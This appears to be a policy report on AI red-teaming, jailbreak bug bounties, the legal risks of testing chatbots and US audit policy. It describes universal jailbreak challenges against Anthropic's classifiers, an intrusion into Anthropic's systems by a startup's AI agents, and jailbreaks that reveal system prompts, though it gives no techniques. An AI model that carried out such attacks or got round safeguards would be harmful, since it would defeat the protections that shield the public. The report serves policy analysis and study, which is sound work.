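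The 2024 event tried to define what counts as a failure. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that the model behaved in ways its documentation didn't describe, rather than complete set challenges. The main document was the model card, which explains what a model is for and how well it works. The winner of the prize for best single submission compares the card to a nutrition label in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

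*To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes a public testing event whose organisers began by telling the hackers that they would fail to find any flaws. Over the next two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid participants who showed that the documentation needed to change.

This gave the judges a written standard, but that standard was only as good as the model card. If a card doesn't mention whether a model should answer medical questions, a judge can't easily say whether a bad medical answer counts as a flaw. The developer can also resolve a valid report by correcting the card, which is quick and helps careful readers but doesn't change how the model behaves.

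Judging reports also takes a lot of labour. At half an hour each, assessing the 200 reports would have taken 100 hours, enough to occupy seven people for eight hours a day throughout the event. McGregor and colleagues describe technical, legal and ethical difficulties with the process, and their recommendations include how to staff a safety programme. A company that opens a bounty without enough qualified judges will keep its testers waiting or make poor decisions.

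### Paying people to break safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered their largest safety rewards for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions, mostly about biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has published detailed results from two trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers.

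In the first trial described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten questions. None found a universal jailbreak. But the early version of the system they tested refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so it wasn't practical to release.

Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. On the last two days, four of the 339 entrants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have encouraged people to keep trying. It eventually paid $55,000, all of it to those four entrants, which averages about $15 per hour across all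 participants.

Judging was complicated even though the questions were fixed. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and it wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic's staff then decided which successes were universal, which determined who won the $20,000 top prize. Four entrants had obtained detailed answers to every question, but the staff accepted one, called another borderline, and ruled that two didn't qualify.

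Later programmes have offered larger rewards:

| Programme | Target | Who could take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first trial | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Invited testers | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anyone | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Invited testers | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Accepted applicants | $25,000 |
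| OpenAI, from April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Accepted applicants | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing | Its latest, most advanced model | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |

The larger rewards could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that the companies want more people to look. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both reserved the full reward for the first universal jailbreak, which gives people less reason to start if they expect a rival to find one first. Anthropic's ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, so a second finder with a different technique can still earn money. But Anthropic sets the amount at its sole discretion, using an internal scoring guide.

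### The Cathedral dispute

McGregor and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI flaw reporting could begin with hostility between reporters and companies. A dispute in October 2026 suggests what that might look like, although it concerned a company's business systems rather than a model's behaviour.

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office. It told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' business software. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages.

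Cathedral had run its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty. Ifeng's *AI Startup Founded by Former DOGE Members Says It Breached Anthropic's Internal Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, gives both accounts. Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software had been enough to get into one of the most advanced companies. It maintained that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

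Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. It said the agents had reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with its models, the models' weights or the code of its AI systems. It also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' tools, and that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems.

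The two accounts of how long it took are compatible if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the successful attempt. The charge of rule-breaking is harder for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic wrote the rules, was the target, and decided whether Cathedral had complied, while Cathedral sells security tools and benefits from a dramatic story. Alex Stamos, head of security at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the *Post*'s invitation and thought the problem was real. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though many companies struggle with this.

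Cathedral can be right about the weakness even if it broke the rules. A neutral judge with access to both sides' logs could settle what the agents did, but bounties seldom provide one. When a company's systems include outside software, its permission to test them doesn't necessarily extend to its suppliers' products.

### What a quiet bounty means

A bounty may receive few valid reports because the system has few flaws or because few people looked hard. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how much searching took place, and Anthropic's two trials are unusual in including estimates of this.

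If people found universal jailbreaks at random, at the public trial's average rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The two trials used different versions of the safeguards and different questions, and the public one gave testers instant feedback that real attackers wouldn't have, so their rates may differ. But finding no universal jailbreaks in the first trial could confidently rule out only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. A criminal group with ten full-time members could work 1,000 hours in under three weeks.

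A successful attack doesn't mean a safeguard is useless. The attacks in the public trial took skilled people days of work, and Anthropic left the safeguards unchanged throughout, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A well-documented bounty can help show how much effort an attack takes, which is more useful to know than whether one is possible.

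No bounty can certify that a company is safe. Unlike an auditor with good access, testers can't examine the company's internal models or records. They also have little financial reason to look for problems that pay badly. The entire prize fund for Twitter's bias challenge was less than a sixth of one top reward in OpenAI's biology programme.

### Who is left out

OpenAI (2026) requires participants in its biology programme to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has similar terms for its ongoing programme. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. These terms put off academics and journalists, who need to publish. They also mean the public learns how the safeguards performed only if the company decides to disclose it.

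The companies have good reasons for some of this. A published jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon, and the list of test questions would give attackers ideas. Vetting keeps out people who want the dangerous answers for themselves. Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it limited that year's programme to invited testers so that it could give a smaller group timely feedback. Open programmes can also be hard to sustain. Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports about its products through its open-source bounty, according to SecurityWeek.

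These reasons don't apply to the pharmacist's report of bad advice about blood thinners, but the pharmacist may have nowhere to claim a reward. OpenAI's general safety bounty might pay for the report, since it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. But the pharmacist would have to do the work before finding out whether the report qualifies.

The danger of publishing a jailbreak doesn't justify keeping all the results secret. A company could report how many people took part, how long they searched, how many valid reports they made and how much it paid them, without describing any techniques. Anthropic published most of these figures for its public trial in 2025.

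## Is it legal to test an AI model without the company's permission?

Researchers who can't accept a bounty's confidentiality terms, or whose findings no bounty covers, can still test a public chatbot through an ordinary account. In the United States this is unlikely to be a crime if they only type prompts and read the answers. But it may break their contract with the company, which can close their accounts.

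The pharmacist who asked about missed doses of a blood thinner probably broke no rules, because patients ask the same question. A researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot will write racist abuse has to ask for some, and companies' usage policies generally forbid such requests. Four things could then go wrong:

| Risk | Who can act | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the account | The company | Anything the company considers a breach of its terms |
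| A lawsuit for breach of contract | The company | A breach of the terms |
| The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors, or the company in a civil suit | Entering a computer, or part of one, without authorisation |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Usually the copyright owner; prosecutors if the person acted wilfully for financial gain | Getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work |

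### Losing the account

The company can close an account without going to court. The film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce pictures very close to copyrighted ones. After he published early results, Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added to its terms a threat of legal action against users who try to infringe copyright.

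*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) describes how such bans discourage other researchers. Researchers who lose an account can't use it for their other projects either, so some choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors, who include Southen, and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is.

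Researchers can avoid bans by downloading a model and running it on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models for this reason. But the most widely used chatbots run only on their developers' servers, where companies can most easily exclude critics.

### What counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. For years it was unclear whether someone with a valid password broke this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to look up that information, even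 though his department forbade him to do it for private gain.

A researcher who uses a valid account to ask a chatbot forbidden questions is in a similar position. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, as a technical barrier can. A ban also weakens the researcher's position. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Opening a new account after a ban may therefore be riskier than the test that led to the ban.

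In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Its definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". They must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The definition covers someone who finds that a chatbot leaks other users' messages, but it doesn't obviously cover someone who finds that the chatbot writes warmer job references for men, because that isn't a security failure.

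Bias researchers benefit more from another part of the policy, under which breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. But the policy only guides federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still apply its own computer-crime law. A later administration could also withdraw the policy.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Congress wrote Section 1201 to stop piracy, such as breaking the encryption on a film. Because copyright also protects software, the law can also apply to people who break a digital lock to study a program. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but AI researchers feared that it didn't cover research on bias and other harmful output.

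According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. His supporters were HackerOne, OpenPolicy, a group of academics that included Longpre, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for such research. They wanted the exemption to cover AI "trustworthiness" more generally, including sexual imagery, fake content and copyright infringement.

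The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into AI trustworthiness and safety, and Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the department and members of Congress called for specific legal protections. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote it, had argued for the exemption at the Office's hearing.

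The named opponents were ACT, a trade association for app makers; the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition called Joint Creators II. No leading AI developer was among them. The opponents argued that the exemption was too broad and might cover disc players with AI features, or "any computer under the sun". They also thought that Congress should settle such a new question, and that the supporters had not identified any digital lock that blocked them.

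### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with the opponents on that last point. She narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies run as online services, because the supporters' evidence was about those. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. But the supporters also had to prove that section 1201 prevented it, and she examined the three barriers they had named.

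Companies require users to have accounts. A password check is a standard example of a measure that controls access, and breaking into the system behind it could violate section 1201. But the researchers described logging in with valid details, including on new accounts opened after a ban. Most federal trial courts that have considered the matter say this isn't circumvention, even when the user lacks permission. (Perlmutter added that she wasn't approving of the conduct, only finding that this law didn't cover it.)

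Companies also limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. In Perlmutter's view, such a limit doesn't control access to a work, because it requires users to wait rather than enter a password or code. OpenAI's documentation explained how to program the pauses needed to stay within its limits.

The last barrier was the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful answers. Perlmutter found that these don't block access to the model, since an almost infinite variety of prompts pass through them. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system processes it like any other prompt. A company that objects relies on its terms of service.

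She also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. In one study, researchers had limited their tests of the Chinese chatbot Ernie because its maker, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. They didn't mention worrying about copyright law, and they reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Southen had finished his project, and nothing suggested that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. Perlmutter concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms through their terms and enforcement. An exemption wouldn't remove those obstacles, and it might wrongly imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

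The NTIA, which advises the Register on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and request limits but supported an exemption anyway. It thought a jailbreak could count as circumvention if it made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions the developer gives it. It also believed the academics who said the law had discouraged them, and noted that breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201. A researcher might risk a ban but not a federal copyright claim, in which a court can award $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a court counted each prompt as a separate act, 100 prompts could cost $20,000 to $250,000.

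Perlmutter replied that the academics had made vague statements and named no abandoned project. She didn't require proof of a lawsuit, but her standard was hard to meet because researchers seldom publish accounts of studies they decided not to do. She was probably right on the main point, since an exemption from copyright law would not have given Southen his account back.

The NTIA also asked her to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some AI trustworthiness research. She declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand the exemption. It requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission, and a researcher who tests a chatbot against the company's wishes has neither.

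The Librarian accepted all her recommendations on 25 October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said the refusal wasn't a statement about the merits of the research.

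### What the refusal left researchers with

The refusal helped researchers in one respect, because they can cite the Office's reasoning in their defence if a company threatens to sue over jailbreak prompts under section 1201. This matters because, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains, banned researchers sometimes open new accounts to continue their work. But the Office's view doesn't bind a court, and it rests on a record that Perlmutter called thin. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that breaking encryption for AI research with no security purpose probably remains illegal. It also reported that the Justice Department was exploring protections under the anti-hacking law for people who disclose AI flaws.

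The next round of exemptions has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due in August 2026, and in October the Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The overview names only the class on repairing computer programs, so it's unclear from the overview whether any of the other nine covers AI research. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the protection for security research should continue until October 2030.

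### Promises not to sue or suspend

If companies' terms are the main obstacle, companies can remove it themselves. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked the major developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue could still stop their work by suspending their accounts. In their June 2024 policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out that Congress already encourages companies to protect security research, but not AI safety research.

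The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* tied the promise of legal protection to each developer's own rules of engagement, which lets the developer decide which research to protect.

In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of terms that any company can adopt (HackerOne 2026). Deciding what counts as good faith may be difficult. For ordinary security research, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* tells people to ask about borderline conduct beforehand and to settle disagreements by common best practice. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, but according to Longpre and colleagues, AI researchers still disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish the prompts they used.

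Developers have so far permitted particular kinds of testing, as in OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks. A study of whether a chatbot favours one political party may fall outside both. No leading developer appears to have publicly promised not to sue or suspend anyone for good-faith research, whatever kind of flaw it concerns.

### The case for keeping control

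Companies have good reasons to be careful, because a researcher testing whether a model will help make a weapon sends much the same messages as someone who wants the weapon. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 2,000 accounts, and 20 of them belong to real researchers. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, some attackers would claim it too. If 200 of them did, only 20 of the 220 claims, or 9%, would be true.

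Testing could also harm privacy. A test might reveal somebody's personal data, and a company that has to distinguish researchers from attackers may read more of its customers' conversations. Testing also costs money, which could make it harder to offer the public free or cheap services. Perlmutter wrote that if she had needed to consider an exemption for unauthorised use of companies' servers, she would have weighed the risk of abuse and the cost of computing.

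These arguments are stronger against an unconditional right to an account than against a promise not to sue. A company that promises not to sue good-faith researchers can still suspend suspicious accounts and sue attackers. It can limit its costs by capping free requests or charging for extra ones. But the power to ban people also protects companies from embarrassment, and a company that has just read an unflattering study is a poor judge of whether the study's author acted in good faith.

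### Registration, vetting and appeals

Researchers could register before they start, so that the company knows why an account is sending alarming requests. But the company then also learns who is about to test what, and could turn away known critics or treat their accounts differently. Registration also can't help people who find a flaw by accident.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account. In the example above, if an independent panel approved 90% of the 20 researchers and 5% of the 200 attackers, 18 researchers and 10 attackers would get protected accounts. Researchers would then hold 64% of those accounts, up from 9%. The 10 attackers would still be a serious problem if approval switched off the model's safeguards. If the safeguards stayed on, approval would mainly give attackers more attempts, and the company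 could still suspend an account that showed signs of real harm.

Independent vetting would also reduce favouritism. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing somebody at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its access programmes, and that outsiders might never hear back. But a panel of universities could have its own favourites, and Southen, who works in film, might not have known which university to ask.

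Longpre and colleagues' alternative is a transparent way to appeal a suspension. Researchers wouldn't have to notify the company in advance, so this would suit journalists and people who find flaws by accident, and it wouldn't shield attackers from suspension while they are at work. But the company may replace the model before it decides the appeal, leaving the researcher unable to finish the study. An appeal would need a short deadline and a reviewer from outside the company. Vetting researchers beforehand seems safer for planned tests of the most dangerous abilities, because a company can't reasonably leave an account used for such tests open while it finds out who is using it.

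## How have US federal agencies weighed audits and disclosure?

The NTIA recommended that the government require independent audits of the riskiest AI systems a few months before it backed a copyright exemption for AI researchers. The NTIA can only advise, and no general federal audit requirement for AI followed. Since 2025, federal policy has favoured voluntary testing by the government, though the government has also applied some pressure using powers that Congress created for other purposes.

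### The NTIA's inquiry

NTIA (2023) began its inquiry in April 2023 by asking what would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. The request contained 34 questions, with answers due by 12 June. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), an employee read each of the more than 1,440 comments.

About 1,250 of the comments the NTIA received came from individuals, and about 175 came from organisations or people writing for one. Of those 175, industry wrote 48%, advocacy nonprofits 37% and research organisations 15%. Nearly half of the individuals objected to AI companies training their models on copyrighted work without permission. The NTIA left that subject almost entirely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which were already studying it.

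The NTIA didn't weigh positions by how many comments supported each. Goodman writes that "many" commenters wanted compulsory measures and "others" preferred voluntary ones, but gives no count for either group.

### Eight recommendations

The NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024. It describes accountability as a chain that runs from information to evaluation to consequences, and it sorts its eight recommendations into three groups (NTIA, 2024).

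| Group | Subject | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Audits and auditors | Write guidelines for audits and help set up certificates for auditors |
| Guidance | Disclosure and access | Standardise what developers reveal about a system's data, tests and limits, perhaps on labels like those on food |
| Guidance | Liability | Consult legal experts and affected communities on who should answer for harm |
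| Support | People and tools | Pay for test data, computing power, training and independent red-teaming |
| Support | Research | Fund better tests and safer ways to give outsiders access |
| Requirements | Independent evaluations | Make audits and inspections compulsory for some high-risk systems |
| Requirements | Government capacity | Employ experts on risks that cross sectors, and keep registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits |
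| Requirements | Contracting | Make suppliers and grant recipients follow sound risk-management practices |

The call for compulsory audits went furthest. Agencies would use existing powers, or ask for new ones, to "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" of systems with a high risk of harming people's rights or safety. Alan Davidson, who then headed the NTIA, told reporters that high risk would look different in each sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). The hospital chatbot would probably qualify, because an error in a discharge letter can harm a patient, but the same underlying model might not if a shop used it to write product descriptions. The requirement is therefore hard to apply to a frontier developer, whose model can be used for both, and Goodman concedes that it is difficult to label a system high-risk without knowing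 its use.

Under NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024), auditors would at least check a company's claims about how well its system works and how the company controls it. They would also apply criteria that don't depend on those claims, such as data quality and the company's efforts to prevent harm. Some systems would need audits both before and after release. Makers of certain high-risk systems might also have to prove their claims or obtain a certificate before launch. The NTIA accepted that this would slow these companies down, and thought the delay would give oversight time to catch up.

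The NTIA also accepted that auditing was still immature, so the government might not yet be able to require audits of every high-risk system and might have to delay some requirements. But it expected the profession to grow faster if the law required audits. New York's hiring law offers some support for this, because it created a small auditing industry, though one without firm standards.

In *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, a speech at Yale, Davidson (2024) compared the plan with financial auditing. Investors can tell whether a company has the money it claims because accountants share accepted rules and answer for their work. Davidson told reporters that building a similar system for AI could take years, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*. In the meantime, agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Equal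 Employment Opportunity Commission could add audits to their own rules. That would put people who understand medicine in charge of medical AI, but it wouldn't produce a regulator for general-purpose models, which is one reason the NTIA also wanted experts who worked across sectors.

### Access for researchers and reports of flaws

The NTIA thought researchers should get as much access as they need to answer their question. A researcher studying discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, while one studying what a thief could do with a stolen model needs the access the thief would have. Because such access puts secrets and private data at risk, Goodman suggests vetting researchers and monitoring what they do with sensitive parts of a system.

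Several commenters asked for a safe harbor for researchers, but the NTIA did not recommend one. It wrote that independent evaluation might depend on protecting researchers from liability and exposing auditors to it, and proposed that legal experts meet to work out the details.

Commenters proposed adapting vulnerability disclosure practices from software security to AI, including bug bounties, incentives for companies to handle reports responsibly, and a naming system for AI vulnerabilities modelled on the CVE catalogue. Goodman calls these "sound ideas that merit further consideration" and singles out bounties. She also warns about making red-teamers sign confidentiality agreements, as Anthropic and OpenAI would later do in their biology bounties. The NTIA proposed a national database of AI incidents. But the eight final recommendations include bounties only as one way to support independent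 testing, and none would require a company to respond to someone who reports a flaw, such as a pharmacist who finds bad advice about blood thinners.

### The argument over compulsory audits

NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) lists some commenters on each side. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, wanted compulsory audits. It argued that a certificate usually shows only that a company followed guidelines that it or its industry wrote. The accounting firm PwC wanted companies to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained or say that they had done no accountability work. PwC sells assurance, but its proposal would have solved a problem New York later had, which was that nobody could tell why an employer had published no audit. Anthropic recommended compulsory adversarial testing before release, either through the National Institute of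 Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, or by giving researchers access.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred voluntary measures. OpenAI also preferred voluntary testing before release, but it supported licences for future models more capable than any already shown to be safe. The two AI companies' positions were therefore closer than a simple split between compulsory and voluntary measures suggests.

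The Chamber said an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, called the cost modest compared with that of developing AI. Both can be right, since a $300,000 audit would take 15% of a start-up's $2 million budget but 0.03% of a larger company's $1 billion budget. The NTIA thought audits would become cheaper with standard modules and with tools that let auditors ask specific questions without collecting all of a company's data.

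Immature standards were a harder problem. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers' personnel chiefs, opposed outside audits of hiring tools for the time being because there was no agreed way to measure the tools' bias. International standards usually take about three years to write. Goodman found that buying the standards commenters cited would cost more than $1,700, which discourages the affected public from taking part. CDT pointed out that some standards also contain political choices. For example, a bias standard may have to specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

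Some of those who feared that audits could give false assurance wanted stricter rules. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit mainly to escape blame. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued that systems built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the biggest companies and overburden small ones. They wanted companies to have to prove that their products were harmless. But Engine, which represents start-ups, said that compulsory licences would also protect the biggest companies by making it harder for newcomers to compete.

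The NTIA kept the audit requirement and mostly treated these objections as reasons to limit, delay and subsidise audits. It restricted the requirement to high-risk systems because of the cost, and proposed public support for standards and auditors. To guard against false assurance, it wanted auditors to publish their methods and the government to keep making its own inspections. This was a sensible compromise, but the NTIA set no date for the delayed requirements and didn't say how good the standards had to be before audits became mandatory, so opponents could have kept calling mandatory audits premature for years.

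Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the whole approach on the day NTIA's report came out. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar said the government should help businesses hire more developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. The objection about money is strongest for small companies and weak for frontier developers, for whom an audit costs very little. It also leaves out customers such as hospitals, which might buy AI sooner if someone independent had checked it. The argument about adaptability is better, because New York wrote one measure of bias into its rules and auditors had to keep calculating it even where it revealed little.

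### What NIST, the FTC and CISA could already do

NIST had published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations use it to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The maker of the hospital chatbot could follow the framework carefully, find that one letter in forty lacks a warning, record the figure and launch anyway. Goodman argues more generally that complying with flexible standards doesn't show that a company has reduced its risks to an acceptable level. The NTIA's recommendation on contracting could have given the framework more force, because companies would have had to follow it or something like it to get federal money.

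Since 2002, NIST has also tested the accuracy of commercial face recognition software and published the results, which have shown differences in accuracy by race and sex. NIST runs the same test on many companies' products, so buyers can compare them, which is an advantage over most private audits.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can take companies to court for unfair or deceptive practices. It can't order every AI developer to undergo an audit, but it has required outside assessments in many settlements over privacy and data security. In other cases it has made companies destroy algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. If the chatbot's maker advertised an error rate below one in a thousand when the true rate was one in forty, the FTC could allege deception. If the maker had promised nothing, the FTC would need to show that the chatbot was likely to harm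 consumers and that its benefits didn't outweigh the harm, which is usually harder.

Facebook's experience shows how such an assessment can fail. A 2012 FTC settlement required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In 2017 PwC, the assessor Facebook had hired, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had learned during the period under review that an app developer had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter terms. The FTC now has to approve the assessor, who may not rely mainly on the word of Facebook's managers. These changes address two familiar weaknesses of private audits, that companies choose their own auditors and that auditors depend on what companies tell them.

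CISA, the cybersecurity agency, treats AI as a kind of software. In August 2023, two of its officials wrote that vulnerabilities in AI systems should get identifiers such as CVE numbers, and that the usual security practices still apply. This lets developers use the reporting procedures they already have, and CISA's later playbook for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities takes the same approach. The approach does little about failures such as a missing drug warning, but Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, describe a House bill under which NIST would also track AI failures and other flaws.

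### What became of the advice

The NTIA designed its recommendations to build on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The NTIA's report was only advice, so there was nothing to revoke, but the White House no longer supported the new requirements it proposed.

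Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more research on evaluating AI and for an event at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. It also encouraged agencies and companies to share information about AI vulnerabilities. It gave a central role in testing to CAISI, the NIST body called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The plan didn't call for compulsory independent audits. It told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

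The government kept stricter rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them and to have someone who didn't work on the system review its risks. A veterans' hospital that wanted to use the discharge-letter chatbot would probably have to do both, unless it got a waiver. But the reviewer can work for the same agency, so the review is an internal check.

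In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of their right to free speech. The order also gave a task to the NTIA, which had recommended compulsory audits less than two years earlier. The agency runs a large broadband grant programme, and it was told to set terms under which states with onerous AI laws would lose some of that money. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but a state that needs the grants may hesitate to pass such a law.

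### Voluntary access and export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Hecht and colleagues explain that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a broader release. The order covers models whose hacking abilities reach a classified threshold, and the government is to develop classified tests to identify them. A model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful for making a biological weapon might therefore fall outside the framework. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

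CAISI had already been testing models under voluntary agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. In 2025 its staff found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer for the customer. Together, the vulnerabilities could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Few private audits have led to such a quick result, though security vulnerabilities like these are easier to fix than problems with how a safety team is run.

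Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The dispute was over the jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon researchers had found. Both models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

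The description seems fair, since a developer that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market will think hard before refusing a voluntary test. But under an ordinary licensing law, developers would at least have known what they had to prove, how long a decision could take and where to appeal. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign countries and foreign nationals, not to judge whether a chatbot's safeguards are good enough. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't apply to how many models the government has tested or how it decides what to do with the results.

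### Government testers and private auditors

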